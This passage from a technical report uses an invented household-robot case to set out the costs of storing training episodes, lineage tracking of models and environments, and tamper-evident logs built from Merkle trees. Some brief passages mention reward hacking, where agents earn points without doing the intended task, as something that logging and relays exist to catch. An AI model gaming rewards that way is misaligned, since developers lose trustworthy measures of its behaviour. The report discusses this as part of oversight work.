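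After the last original machine fails, investigators can still run the old weights on newer chips. They would first have to replay the sample there and check that hot ovens glowed, and grippers burned, about as often as in the stored videos. They could then estimate how often each version of the world model generated a harmless hot oven, but they could no longer be sure what the robot saw in any episode whose video the company had deleted.

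## What it costs to store the experience itself

If the household-robot company keeps every video, its investigators can watch the hot-oven episodes without regenerating them. Storing a million videos for five years would cost about $5,000 with the cheapest cloud storage. That price depends on compression, which discards part of what the robot saw.

### The size of a million episodes

A 720p frame has 1,280 × 720 pixels, and each pixel takes three bytes. At 24 frames per second, a two-minute episode has 2,880 frames, so its raw size is

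1,280 × 720 × 3 × 2,880 ≈ 8 GB

A video file at 5 megabits per second needs only 75 MB for the same two minutes. The recipe is much smaller. If each of the robot's 2,880 actions consists of four two-byte numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for its grip, the actions take up 23 KB. The prompt, seed, hashes and settings fit in another 2 KB.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly prices that come to about 2 cents per gibibyte (1.07 GB) for Standard storage and 0.12 cents for Archive storage over a 730-hour month. But Archive customers also pay a fee to read their data, and they pay for at least a year of storage even if they delete the data sooner.

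| What the company keeps | One episode | One million episodes | Five years, Standard | Five years, Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | 8 GB | 8 PB | $8.9 million | $534,000 |
| Video at 5 Mbit/s | 75 MB | 75 TB | $84,000 | $5,000 |
| Text trajectory, for comparison | 200 KB | 200 GB | $224 | $13 |
| Recipe | 25 KB | 25 GB | $28 | $2 |

The text row is for an agent that types commands and reads the responses, with 50,000 tokens per episode at four bytes each, or 200 KB. Mostly numeric trajectories are about as small. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) describes a public collection of 350,000 trajectories that takes up 56 GB, an average of 160 KB each, even though some are recordings of Atari games.

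Very small files can cost more to handle than to store. According to AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page, two archive classes add 40 KB of billable metadata to every file, which is more than the size of a recipe. Google Cloud charges 5 cents per 1,000 uploads to Archive storage, so uploading a million recipes separately would cost $50, while storing them for five years would cost only $2. The company should therefore bundle thousands of recipes into each file.

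### When regenerating is cheaper

The company could also keep only the recipes and regenerate an episode when somebody asks for it. Let *s* be the monthly price of storing one episode, *m* the number of months, *p* the chance that investigators will need the episode, and *G* the cost of regenerating it. Storage costs *s* × *m* whether or not anyone watches the video. Regeneration costs *G*, but only with probability *p*. Storing is therefore cheaper when

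s × m < p × G

The recipe's own cost doesn't appear because the company keeps the recipe either way. For compressed video over 60 months, *s* × *m* is 8.4 cents in Standard storage and 0.5 cents in Archive storage.

*G* depends on the price of accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run neural networks. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 on 28 November. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for the older H100 in mid-October. If the world model runs in real time, an episode takes a thirtieth of an hour, so *G* is the number of accelerators times the hourly price, divided by 30. The number of accelerators each world uses depends on the model, so the table includes several values.

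| Accelerators per world | Cost of regenerating one episode | Storing in Standard is cheaper if *p* is above | Storing in Archive is cheaper if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | $0.09 | 92% | 5.5% |
| 1 B200 | $0.32 | 26% | 1.6% |
| 4 B200s | $1.27 | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| 8 B200s | $2.54 | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 72 B200s | $22.85 | 0.37% | 0.02% |

The largest case corresponds to a real server with 72 B200s, which AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists at $762 an hour, or $10.58 per chip.

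Accelerator prices vary widely between sellers and from month to month. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that AWS charges $5.97 an hour for a reserved H100, more than twice the EconoTimes figure. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) gives $12.36 an hour for a B200 from July. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. If accelerator prices double, the percentages in the table halve, but most of the differences between rows remain.

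*p* is the hardest number to estimate. If the company somehow knew that it would have to investigate hot ovens, and could identify all 2,000 relevant episodes from their prompts, *p* would average 0.2% over the whole log. With eight B200s per world, regenerating those episodes would cost about $5,000, the same as archiving all one million videos for five years.

But the prompts don't mention ovens that the world model added on its own. To find those, the investigators would have to regenerate everything, which would take about 267,000 accelerator-hours and cost $2.5 million. Even a 1% chance of needing such a search adds $25,000 to the expected cost of relying on recipes, five times the price of the archive. The search would also take 11 days on 1,000 rented B200s, and during that time the robots already in customers' homes would keep reaching into ovens.

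Reading the archive also costs money, though much less. Google Cloud's retrieval fee is 5 cents per gibibyte, or about $7 for the 2,000 oven episodes and $3,500 for the whole log. Sending the whole log over the internet to an outside auditor would add about $7,800 in network charges at the rates that apply in most of the world.

The comparison assumes exact replay, so that paying *G* brings back the original episode. If exact replay isn't possible, the company may pay *G* and get a different episode, which makes the case for storing video stronger than the table suggests. Recipes make more sense for environment programs, which can often replay exactly on an ordinary processor at little cost. Recipes also compare better with raw frames than with video. With eight B200s per world, archiving an episode's raw frames would be worthwhile only if the chance of needing them were at least about 25%,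 once the retrieval fee is included.

### What compression removes

At 5 Mbit/s, a video is about 100 times smaller than the frames it came from. Compression achieves this by storing changes between frames, keeping colour at a lower resolution than brightness, and rounding off fine detail. It can remove faint steam or a dull red glow, because both differ only slightly from their surroundings. An investigator who sees no glow in the stored video therefore can't rule out that the world model generated one.

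The compressed log also no longer holds the exact pixels that the robot's policy received. If the investigators feed the stored video to checkpoint 3,110, the checkpoint may assign different probabilities to the recorded actions than it did during training. If the judge originally scored the uncompressed frames, it may no longer give the episode 88 points.

Compression seems to do little harm when people only want to train on the data. *Robo-DM* (2025), a system for managing robot datasets, can make data up to 70 times smaller than the version distributed by Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection, with only a marginal loss in training performance. This is less reassuring for someone trying to work out what a robot saw on one occasion, because compression could blur the detail they need.

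The company could avoid the problem by compressing the frames during training and showing the robot the decompressed version. The stored file would then contain exactly what the robot saw. Doing so would add a delay at every step and slightly reduce image quality.

A precaution that takes less storage is to hash each second of raw frames before compressing them. The 120 hashes would take up less than 4 KB per episode. They couldn't restore lost detail, but if the company later regenerated the episode, it could compare hashes to confirm an exact match or find the first second in which the replay differed from the original.

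The company could also store the world model's internal codes. Many video world models don't predict pixels directly. They predict a smaller array of numbers for each short group of frames, and a decoder turns the array into pictures. Suppose the array has one eighth of the picture's width and height, covers four frames at a time, and contains 16 two-byte numbers at each position. The codes for an episode would then take up

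160 × 90 × 16 × 2 × 720 ≈ 330 MB

The codes are 24 times smaller than the raw frames but more than four times larger than the compressed video. Archiving the codes of a million episodes for five years would cost about $22,000.

For the extra money, the investigators would get much closer to the original pixels. They would only have to run the decoder. Its pictures don't go back into the world model, so rounding differences on a newer chip shouldn't grow from one chunk of video to the next. They could also restart the world model from the stored codes just before the gripper entered the oven and see what it would have generated if the robot had waited. But the codes are useless without the right decoder, and a company that rents its world model may receive only the finished pictures.

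### Formats for trajectories

Researchers have developed several standard formats for trajectories, mainly so that other people can train on the data. The formats differ in how much they preserve about the environment.

RLDS, a 2021 format, stores each episode as a sequence of steps in TensorFlow's file format. EnvLogger, a tool that works with RLDS, wraps an environment and records every step as the agent acts. Younis and colleagues point out that RLDS has no built-in way to reconstruct the environment. A developer can add a seed or a model hash as custom metadata, but must remember to do so.

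Younis and colleagues developed a rival format, Minari, at the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the widely used Gymnasium interface for reinforcement learning environments. Minari's recorder saves the environment's specification, any wrappers (code that modifies the environment's behaviour) and a seed for every episode. If the user doesn't supply a seed, Minari draws one. The dataset's creator can list the exact software packages the environment needs, and Minari compares them with the installed versions when somebody rebuilds the environment.

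D4RL, the most widely used benchmark for training on stored trajectories, relied on versions of two simulation packages that nobody maintains any more, and its creators did not store the generation settings with the data. Younis and colleagues therefore had to regenerate its tasks with current software, and the new data are not bit-identical to the old.

Minari would still leave gaps in a record of generated kitchens. It requires only the dataset's name and the numbers of episodes and steps. The specification might identify the environment as "kitchen-v2" without a hash of the world model's weights, and the algorithm field names a policy but not its checkpoint. The robot company could use a callback, a function that runs during recording, to add the prompt, the hashes and the judge's version to each episode. Younis and colleagues acknowledge that reproducibility depends on what the creator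 chooses to record, and that metadata cannot make a nondeterministic simulator deterministic.

The LeRobot format is common in robotics. By September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in it, according to *LeRobot* (2026). *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a collection of demonstrations in which robots recover from failures, follows the format's usual layout, with tables for the robot's states and actions, separate video files for each camera, and a folder of metadata. *RADAR* (2026), a test for robot models, lists the folder's contents, which include the type and shape of each field, the frame rate, a code version, the tasks, and summary statistics for each episode. These statistics can reveal corrupted frames or a signal that never changes.

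Most of this metadata describes the robot's data rather than the world around it. That is reasonable for real robots, since a real kitchen has no seed or weights to record. But a company using LeRobot for generated kitchens would have to add those fields itself.

However, LeRobot's separation of tables and video is useful to investigators. *Uranus* (2026), a simulation system for robot training, takes the same approach further. It keeps the details of each episode in a searchable database and the videos in cloud storage, with an index of where each moment appears in the video file. Users can search for episodes by task or camera without opening any videos. If a person or program had labelled the episodes that involve ovens, the robot's investigators could use a similar system to find them all and fetch only the ten seconds in which the gripper goes in.

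### Deciding what to keep

Archiving a billion episodes like the robot's for five years would cost $5 million, so a larger developer may have to choose which to keep. The table compares four policies for the robot company's one million videos, excluding fees for uploading, moving and reading them.

| Policy | Videos kept | Five-year cost | Hot-oven episodes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in Standard storage | 1,000,000 | $84,000 | All 2,000 |
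| Everything, moved to Archive after three months | 1,000,000 | $9,000 | All 2,000 |
| Triggered capture, if it flags 1% of episodes | 10,000 | $840 | Only those that set off a trigger |
| Random sample | 3,000 | $250 | About 6 |

A random sample is a good way to discover that a flaw exists. If the company kept 3,000 episodes, it would have a 95% chance of keeping at least one example of a flaw present in 0.1% of worlds, since 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> is about 5%. Somebody would still have to recognise the flaw in 100 hours of video. The sample is also small enough to keep as raw frames, which would cost about $1,600 over five years in Archive storage.

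The company can't rely on the same sample to explain a particular episode. If investigators searched the prompts and found a suspicious kitchen, the chance that the company had kept its video would be only 0.3%. The sample would also contain only about three examples of a flaw this rare, too few to compare versions of the world model. If the flaw occurred in 0.1% of the worlds from just one of three equally used versions, the chance of having even one example would fall to 63%. The company could prevent that drop by sampling 3,000 episodes from each version.

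Triggered capture saves an episode when something unusual happens, as a dashcam does after a collision. The trigger might be a burned gripper, a dropped dish or a very low score. The episodes that produced the robot's habit could easily have none of these, because the gripper was unharmed and the judge gave a high score. A trigger on the word "oven" would have caught many of them, but someone would have had to suspect ovens already. Keeping a random sample as well makes the log less dependent on choosing the right triggers in advance.

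*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends keeping full logs of evaluation episodes and only a sample of training episodes if there are too many to log. The advice draws on experiments with one or a few GPUs. Its main purpose is to catch reward hacking, in which an agent earns points without doing what its developers want. Reward hacking raises the score, so developers have to read the trajectories to notice it. A sample is enough once the behaviour has become common.

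For tracing where a habit came from, storing training episodes should take priority over storing evaluations, because the agent learns only from training. Verma's agents also work mainly in text. At Google Cloud's prices, a million text trajectories of 200 KB each cost less than $4 a month in Standard storage, so sampling them would save very little money.

Verma also saves space by logging a hash of each prompt and a digest of each tool's response. The hash is harmless if the developer keeps one full copy of every prompt, but the digest is riskier when the agent has searched the live web, since the full response may not exist anywhere else. A developer might want old episodes back for new analysis as well as after an accident. Verma drew new findings from the logs of finished runs without any new training.

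Finally, a company can move its log through cheaper tiers as it ages. The robot company might keep all its videos in Standard storage for three months, while its developers are still using them, then move them to Archive storage, and eventually delete the videos but keep the recipes. But the videos can expire before anyone notices a problem. The robot trained from January to June, and customers reported the burns only after it went on sale. If the company had deleted each video after 90 days, the January episodes would have been gone before training ended. It would be safer to start the countdown when the last robot trained on those episodes goes out of use, unless the law requires the company to keep them longer.

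## Tracking lineage with machine learning tools

To find every model that a faulty world model could have affected, the household-robot company needs a *lineage graph*, which links each dataset, environment, run and model to its inputs. A stored video of a hot oven doesn't show which models learned from it. These may include a second product built from an old checkpoint, or a smaller model trained to imitate the first robot.

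### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general vocabulary for such graphs, called PROV. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three main types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a checkpoint.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A training update is an activity.
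- An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. The word has a different meaning here than in reinforcement learning.

The relations between entities, activities and agents have past-tense names because they describe what has already happened. An activity *used* one entity, and another entity *wasGeneratedBy* the activity. An activity *wasAssociatedWith* the agent responsible for it, who may have *actedOnBehalfOf* a company. An entity can also be linked directly to an earlier one by *wasDerivedFrom*.

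Because an entity needs fixed aspects, one object can become several entities. In Moreau and Missier's example, a drive uses the entity "car in Boston" and generates the entity "car in Cambridge". In the same way, a training update uses checkpoint 3,113 and generates checkpoint 3,114. This solves a problem specific to reinforcement learning, where the robot helps create the episodes that then change it. Treating each checkpoint as a separate entity turns this loop into a chain in which no checkpoint depends on itself.

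*Used* is a weaker claim than *wasDerivedFrom*. If a painter mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, the activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV has no test for when an influence exists and leaves that judgement to whoever keeps the record. The judgement is very hard to make for a neural network trained on a million episodes, so a lineage graph can show only which episodes could have influenced the robot.

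### The household robot as a graph

Suppose the company groups its million episodes into 1,000 batches, and training ends with update 5,000. One path from an instruction file to the robot in a customer's kitchen would run as follows.

| Activity | Used | Generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | Instruction file 12; prompt-writing model | Prompt batch 620 | Data team |
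| Running episodes | Prompt batch 620; world model version 3; checkpoint 3,110 | Episode batch 620 | Simulation team |
| Scoring | Episode batch 620; judge model; rubric 4 | Scores for batch 620 | Simulation team |
| Training update 3,114 | Checkpoint 3,113; 256 scored episodes, some from batch 620 | Checkpoint 3,114 | Training team |
| Updates 3,115 to 5,000 | The previous checkpoint; more scored episodes | Checkpoint 5,000 | Training team |
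| Release | Checkpoint 5,000; test report | Household robot 1.0 | Product team |

An investigator can start at the last row and work back. The release used checkpoint 5,000, an update generated that checkpoint from the one before, and so on back to the instruction file. The investigator can also follow the same links forward to find everything that a faulty part affected.

### Which models trained on version 3?

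Version 3, the world model after its second update, is suspected of drawing hot ovens without a glow. To find the models that trained on its worlds, the company looks up every activity that used version 3, collects the episodes those activities generated, and lists the training runs that used any of those episodes.

If version 3 was faulty, deciding what to retrain requires a longer search, because a model can inherit the fault without entering a version 3 world. The table adds three invented products to show the difference.

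| Model | Connection to version 3 | Trained on its worlds? | Retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot 1.0 | Used its worlds from update 2,400 onwards | Yes | Yes, from checkpoint 2,399 |
| Compact robot | Learned to imitate household robot 1.0 in real kitchens | No | Yes, after household robot 1.0 |
| Laundry robot | Continued from checkpoint 2,300 in version 2 worlds | No | No |
| Garden robot | The company tested it in version 3 worlds | No | No, but repeat the tests |

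By Moreau and Missier's definition, an entity can't affect an activity before the activity begins to use it, so checkpoint 2,399 is safe. Restarting training there would repeat 52% of the updates instead of all of them.

The links need labels because a search that followed every link would also return the garden robot, whose release used a test report that depended on version 3. PROV allows a *role* on each use, such as "training" or "testing", so the search can ignore the tests.

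The company must also check what it reuses when it repeats the run. If the prompt writer chose tasks based on the robot's test results, as the task setter in *SIMA 2* can, every prompt written after update 2,400 also descends from version 3. A robot that seemed to handle hot ovens well may have received fewer oven tasks. If the company reused those prompts with a repaired world model, the new robot would then get too little practice with ovens.

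The graph alone doesn't justify saying that the compact robot "must be retrained". The robot may never have learned the habit, and testing it with hot ovens would take less work than retraining it. A missing link is more dangerous than an extra one, because if an engineer had copied the weights to the compact robot without logging the copy, that robot wouldn't appear in the results.

### What lineage tools record

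Most developers use tools with their own vocabularies instead of writing PROV by hand. These vocabularies usually translate easily into PROV. In Google's ML Metadata, for instance, an "artifact" corresponds to a PROV entity and an "execution" to a PROV activity.

| Tool | What it versions or tracks | Identifier | Automatic capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Metadata | Datasets, models and other artifacts, and the steps that link them | A number from its database, with a type and a file location | Inputs and outputs of steps in TFX, Google's pipeline software; elsewhere, developers register them in code |
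| MLflow | Training runs, models and input datasets | Run ID; model name and version number; dataset name and digest | Settings, metrics and models from supported libraries, if the developer turns on autologging |
| DVC | Files, folders and processing steps, alongside code in Git | Content hash | Hashes of the inputs and outputs that the developer has declared |
| Weights & Biases Artifacts | Files and folders | Name and version number, plus a checksum of the contents | Links between a run and the artifacts its code declares as inputs or outputs |
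| OpenLineage | Runs of data-processing jobs, and the datasets they read and write | Run ID; names for jobs and datasets, with an optional dataset version | Start, end, inputs and outputs, from systems such as Airflow and Spark |

A lineage graph of generated worlds needs both content hashes and names with version numbers. Names and numbers let people refer to "version 3" and know that it came after version 2. Hashes make it possible to detect when a file has been replaced or when the same file appears under another name.

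DVC comes closest to answering the retraining question by itself. Its `repro` command compares hashes and reruns every step whose declared inputs have changed, followed by the steps that depend on it. If the company replaced version 3 with a repaired file, DVC could rerun generation, scoring and training in order. However, DVC pipelines can't contain loops, and the robot's training alternates between running episodes and updating weights, so the company would have to declare thousands of separate steps. If it declared the whole loop as one step instead, DVC would have no checkpoint inside that step to restart from, and the run would begin again at update 1.

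Automatic capture is also limited to what each tool can observe. If a training script sends videos to a judge over the internet, the lineage graph may not include that connection unless the script's developer adds it.

### Bills of materials and signed build records

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that users can check whether it contains, for example, a library with a known security flaw. Two of the main standards now cover AI. SPDX 3.0, from 2024, has fields for AI models, including hyperparameters, limitations and information about training, and for datasets, including size, collection process and known biases. A "trainedOn" relationship links a model to its training data. CycloneDX 1.5 added model cards, which have a field for the training approach that accepts "reinforcement-learning" as a value.

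Neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 has a dedicated field for a reinforcement learning environment or its generator. SPDX has an "environment" field, but it describes the computing session used to build a piece of software. The robot company could list its world model as a component or add a custom property. But a customer's software would have no standard place to look for it, so a search for version 3 across many companies' products would fail.

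An *attestation* is a signed statement about how a file was made. The in-toto format identifies the file by its hash and attaches a set of claims. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, defines claims about a build, including its parameters, its dependencies and the service that ran it. A developer could treat training as a build and list the hash of version 3 among the dependencies, which would record that the robot trained in version 3's worlds without needing a special field. But SLSA requires only a best-effort list of dependencies, so an attestation that omits version 3 wouldn't prove that the robot never trained in its worlds.

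Model signing has the narrower purpose of letting a customer check that nobody has altered a model since it was signed. A tool hashes the model's files and signs the list of hashes. The signature doesn't describe the environments the model was trained in, so the robot's owner couldn't use it to learn anything about the ovens in them.

### Registries for environments

Developers increasingly share environments through online registries, much as they share software packages. Unlike the bills of materials, these registries have an entry for the environment itself.

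Harbor comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a test of how well AI agents use a computer terminal. A Harbor task consists of an instruction, a container and a test script. Harbor's registry, announced in March (Harbor, 2026), identifies every published task or dataset by a digest, a revision number and optional tags. According to Harbor's *Publishing a dataset*, a dataset is a text file listing each task with its SHA-256 hash, so its exact contents stay clear even as a benchmark changes. This is useful for Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose developers will keep adding, removing and revising tasks for months, according to Shaw's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (2026).

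The AI company Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, where each environment is a Python package. Uploading one computes a content hash, and the author sets a version number. Older versions stay available, according to Prime Intellect's *Create & Upload Environment*, but Prime Intellect also documents a command that lets owners delete a single build. A hash in an old record could therefore refer to a deleted build. The upload guide's example also takes a dependency from GitHub without naming a commit, so installing the same package a month later could bring in different code.

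OpenEnv is a shared format that Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face started. The sample description file in OpenEnv's *Concepts* gives a version number but points to a container image tagged "latest", a tag that can later refer to a different image. The file for OpenEnv's published example, `echo_env`, has no version number, but it is in a Hugging Face repository where every change has a commit hash, which a careful developer would record.

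| Registry | Most exact identifier | Record of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor | SHA-256 hash of each task | Task hash, agent settings, reward, token use, cost and saved files |
| Environments Hub | Content hash of the package | Messages, rewards, errors, and the model and sampling settings for each call; in training, also tokens and their probabilities |
| OpenEnv | Commit hash on Hugging Face | Each step returns an observation, a reward and metadata for the training program to save |

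Harbor's records link a run firmly to its task, but they can lack the token probabilities that an investigator of training needs, because Harbor's reference agent saves them only if the user turns that option on. Prime Intellect's records link a run to its task less firmly. *verifiers v1* describes the "trace", its record of a run, as the single source of truth for everything that accumulates during the run, but the contents Prime Intellect lists for a trace don't include the environment's version. A sample test configuration pins the coding agent to version 0.116.0 but identifies the set of tasks only by name.

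The missing version can matter even to the people who built the environment. For *True Agents Model the World* (2026), Prime Intellect trained models to program in Forth, an uncommon language, while still developing the environment. Different sets of experiments therefore ran on different versions, and the researchers treated the newest results as the most meaningful. As with Echoverse's lodging site, the environment's name alone wouldn't be enough to tell those runs apart.

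Branching traces also complicate the link between an episode and an update. When an agent's conversation grows too long, the software can replace it with a summary and continue from there. This splits the trace into branches, each of which becomes a separate training sample. A lineage link should identify the branch as well as the episode, since training may have used only one of the branches.

Prime Intellect's software can run Harbor tasks and has early support for OpenEnv. The company plans to add OpenReward, another environment framework. Hashes become more useful when tasks move between systems, because the same task may have different names on different registries.

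Harbor keeps unusually complete records of one kind of derivation, rescoring a finished run. Its *Regrade* explains how to do this with a new test script, without running the agent. The original stays unchanged, and the new record contains the original's ID and task hash. The robot company could use the same method to apply a repaired rubric to its stored videos and see which scores change. But the robot has already learned from the old scores, and AI Engineer's *RL environments & simulators* points out that a new training run is needed to find out what an agent would have learned from different rewards.

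### A new environment in every episode

Lineage tools and registries work best with datasets that are finished and named before anyone uses them. The robot's world model generates a million worlds, each used only once. Registering every world as a separate version would create a million entries that nobody would consult.

Versioning the generator makes more sense. The company could publish world model version 3 and its sampler settings as a single environment, then supply the prompt and seed at the start of each episode. According to OpenEnv's *Core API*, the `reset` function already accepts a seed, an episode ID and further arguments, all optional. A generator that changes as it runs needs more versions. POET's next obstacle courses depend on the courses it has kept so far, so the developer would have to save POET's state after every round.

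Episodes can then go into the lineage graph in batches. In PROV, such a group is a *collection*, and both the collection and its members can have their own histories. The graph for the robot would hold 1,000 batches, each with a table of its episodes. A geometry dataset on Hugging Face is arranged similarly, and each task's row gives the file and line number of a fuller record, that record's hash, and the version of the reward rules.

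Every batch should come from a single version each of the generator, judge and rubric. Otherwise a search for version 3 also returns episodes from version 2. Limiting a batch to one checkpoint is harder, since several checkpoints can act within one episode. AI Engineer mentions that TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library, can label each frame with the version of the policy that acted.

Batches are also too coarse for recording what an update used. Suppose each update draws 256 episodes at random from the latest 100 batches. On average, they come from

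100 × (1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>) ≈ 92 batches

A graph that linked updates only to batches would connect this update to 92,000 episodes, though it used only 256. Nearly every update would appear to depend on nearly every recent batch, and the graph would no longer show which episodes trained the robot. Recording the episode IDs for each update avoids this and takes little storage. At 16 bytes each, 256 IDs take up 4 KB, or about 20 MB for all 5,000 updates.

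### Generators and judges behind an outside service

Pinning an environment's package doesn't pin the services it calls. Prime Intellect's web-research environment, deepdive, gets its results from a search service called Serper, so the results the agent sees can change while the package stays the same. OpenEnv allows environments to use a language model as a judge, and if the judge runs on another company's servers, the environment's version number doesn't pin it either.

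PROV's *bundles* are a good way to separate what a customer knows from what it has only been told. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that can have its own author. The robot company could record the requests it sent and the videos it received in one bundle, and the provider's statements about which model made the videos in another. If those statements turned out to be wrong, investigators would know which links to distrust.

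Neither bundle would help if the provider replaced the model without notice, as many providers do. The company could check for changes by sending the same 50 prompts every day and saving the results. If the ovens in those results stopped glowing between 11 and 12 March, the company could treat worlds made before and after the change as coming from two different generators and search accordingly. It would miss any change that didn't affect the results of those 50 prompts.

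Saving every exchange is easier if all requests pass through one relay. Prime Intellect's software places a server between the agent and its language model, and the server records the traffic. A developer could put a similar relay in front of a rented judge or world model. Prime Intellect's server can also rewrite some tool responses, for example to block a way of cheating. The record should then include both the original response and the altered one, because the agent learned from the altered one.

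## Making records tamper-evident

The household-robot company keeps its own records, so it could quietly change them after the first reports of burned grippers. It could replace "rubric 4" with "rubric 3" in thousands of entries, or delete the prompts that called for a tray "right now". Publishing every record during training would prevent this, but would also give competitors the company's prompts and methods. With a *commitment*, the company keeps the records private and gives an outsider a short value calculated from them. If anyone changes the records later, they will no longer match the value.

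### Hashes and hash chains

The value comes from a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the company can't prepare an innocent record with the same hash as the real one and swap it in.

In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If the company changes entry 1, the hash stored in entry 2 no longer matches. Correcting entry 2 changes its hash, so the one stored in entry 3 no longer matches either, and so on to the end. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tools AI agents may use and logs each decision, uses a hash chain and also numbers its entries. Its checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break.

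A company with the only copy of a hash chain can still change entry 1, recompute everything after it, and present a chain with no breaks. A computer can recalculate a million short entries in seconds. *aiAuthZ* therefore also supplies the latest hash, so that the operator can store it somewhere that nobody can rewrite.

### A tree of four episodes

Checking an early entry against the latest hash of a chain requires processing every later entry. A *Merkle tree* shortens the check by combining hashes in pairs.

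SHA-256 is too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a two-digit substitute. It combines two hashes by tripling the left one, adding seven times the right one, and keeping the last two digits. The example has four episodes, whose hashes are 41, 17, 88 and 24.

1. Episodes 1 and 2: 3 × 41 + 7 × 17 = 242, which gives 42.
2. Episodes 3 and 4: 3 × 88 + 7 × 24 = 432, which gives 32.
3. The two pairs: 3 × 42 + 7 × 32 = 350, which gives 50.

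```
              50  (root)
            /    \
          42      32
         /  \    /  \
        41  17  88  24
Episode  1   2   3   4
```

The company deposits only the *root*, 50. If somebody later alters episode 3 and its hash becomes 89, the second pair gives 35 and the root becomes 71.

To prove that episode 3 belongs to the set, the company shows an auditor that episode and two hashes, 24 and 42, while keeping the other three episodes private. The auditor hashes the episode to get 88, combines 88 with 24 to get 32, combines 42 with 32 to get 50, and compares 50 with the deposited root.

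Two digits would be useless as evidence, because about one in every hundred altered files would still fit. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. In a standard version of the tree, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the hashes are

leaf = H(0 ‖ record)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

where ‖ means "followed by". The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes inside the tree as a record.

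Each additional hash in a proof doubles the number of episodes the tree can hold. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 episodes, so proving that the tree contains one of the robot's million episodes takes at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With a billion episodes, the proof would take 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### Depositing the root in time

Certificate Transparency already uses such trees to protect websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate confirming that the site belongs to the bank. A certification authority could mistakenly issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal. Authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested. This allows others to detect a false certificate, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. The log returns a signed timestamp for each submission,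 and if the certificate then doesn't appear in the log, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents, reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

These logs are append-only, and an operator can show this with a *consistency proof*. Suppose the robot company adds four more episodes to its tree, with a combined hash of 19. The new root is 3 × 50 + 7 × 19 = 283, which gives 83. Anyone who kept the old root needs only the 19 to check that the first four episodes are still there, unchanged. A dishonest operator could still show one tree to an auditor and a different one to a regulator. Both trees would pass every check, so the auditor and the regulator need to compare roots.

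*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 by the internet's main standards body, describes a service for registering any signed statement about a product. It compares registering a statement to having it notarised. The service checks the signature, records the statement and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline. If a record is too large or too sensitive to send, a company can register just its hash.

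The outsider has to be independent of the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log controlled by the operator still requires people to trust the operator. The robot company could use a public log, a timestamping service or a regulator as the outsider.

The company also has to deposit the root before anyone has a reason to change the records. A root deposited in September, after the complaints, would prove only that the records hadn't changed since September. Depositing one every evening from January to June would take less than 6 KB in total and leave the company at most a day to alter a record undetected.

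The robot company can commit to some things earlier. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking AI training, registers the roots of the starting model and the dataset before training begins. The company has no dataset in January, but it could commit to the world model, the rubric and a rule for choosing each episode's seed. Without such a rule, it could generate ten versions of every kitchen and log only the most favorable one.

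A deposit meant to last for years also depends on the log's signatures. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US government's post-quantum standards. If a log's signatures became forgeable, someone could produce a receipt with a false date. The company should use post-quantum signatures and re-register old roots before their signatures become unsafe.

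### Salts and selective disclosure

An auditor studying the judge's scores may not need to see any prompts. The company can build a small tree for each episode, with one leaf per field, and use its root as the episode's leaf in the large tree. It can then reveal the rubric and the score while withholding the prompt. The robot's sample record has ten fields, so a proof for one field needs up to four more hashes, which brings the whole proof to at most 768 bytes.

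However, short fields are easy to guess from their hashes. A score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. Prompts can be guessed too. If the company built them from 100 rooms, 100 objects and 100 instructions, an ordinary computer could try all one million combinations in seconds.

The solution is a *salt*, a random value that the company adds to each field before hashing it:

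leaf = H(0 ‖ salt ‖ field)

With a 16-byte salt, anyone guessing a field's value must also guess the salt, which has 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. When the company reveals a field, it also reveals that field's salt so that the auditor can recalculate the hash. Every field needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would expose the other fields to guessing. The salts for a million episodes would take up 160 MB, and losing them would make the commitment impossible to check.

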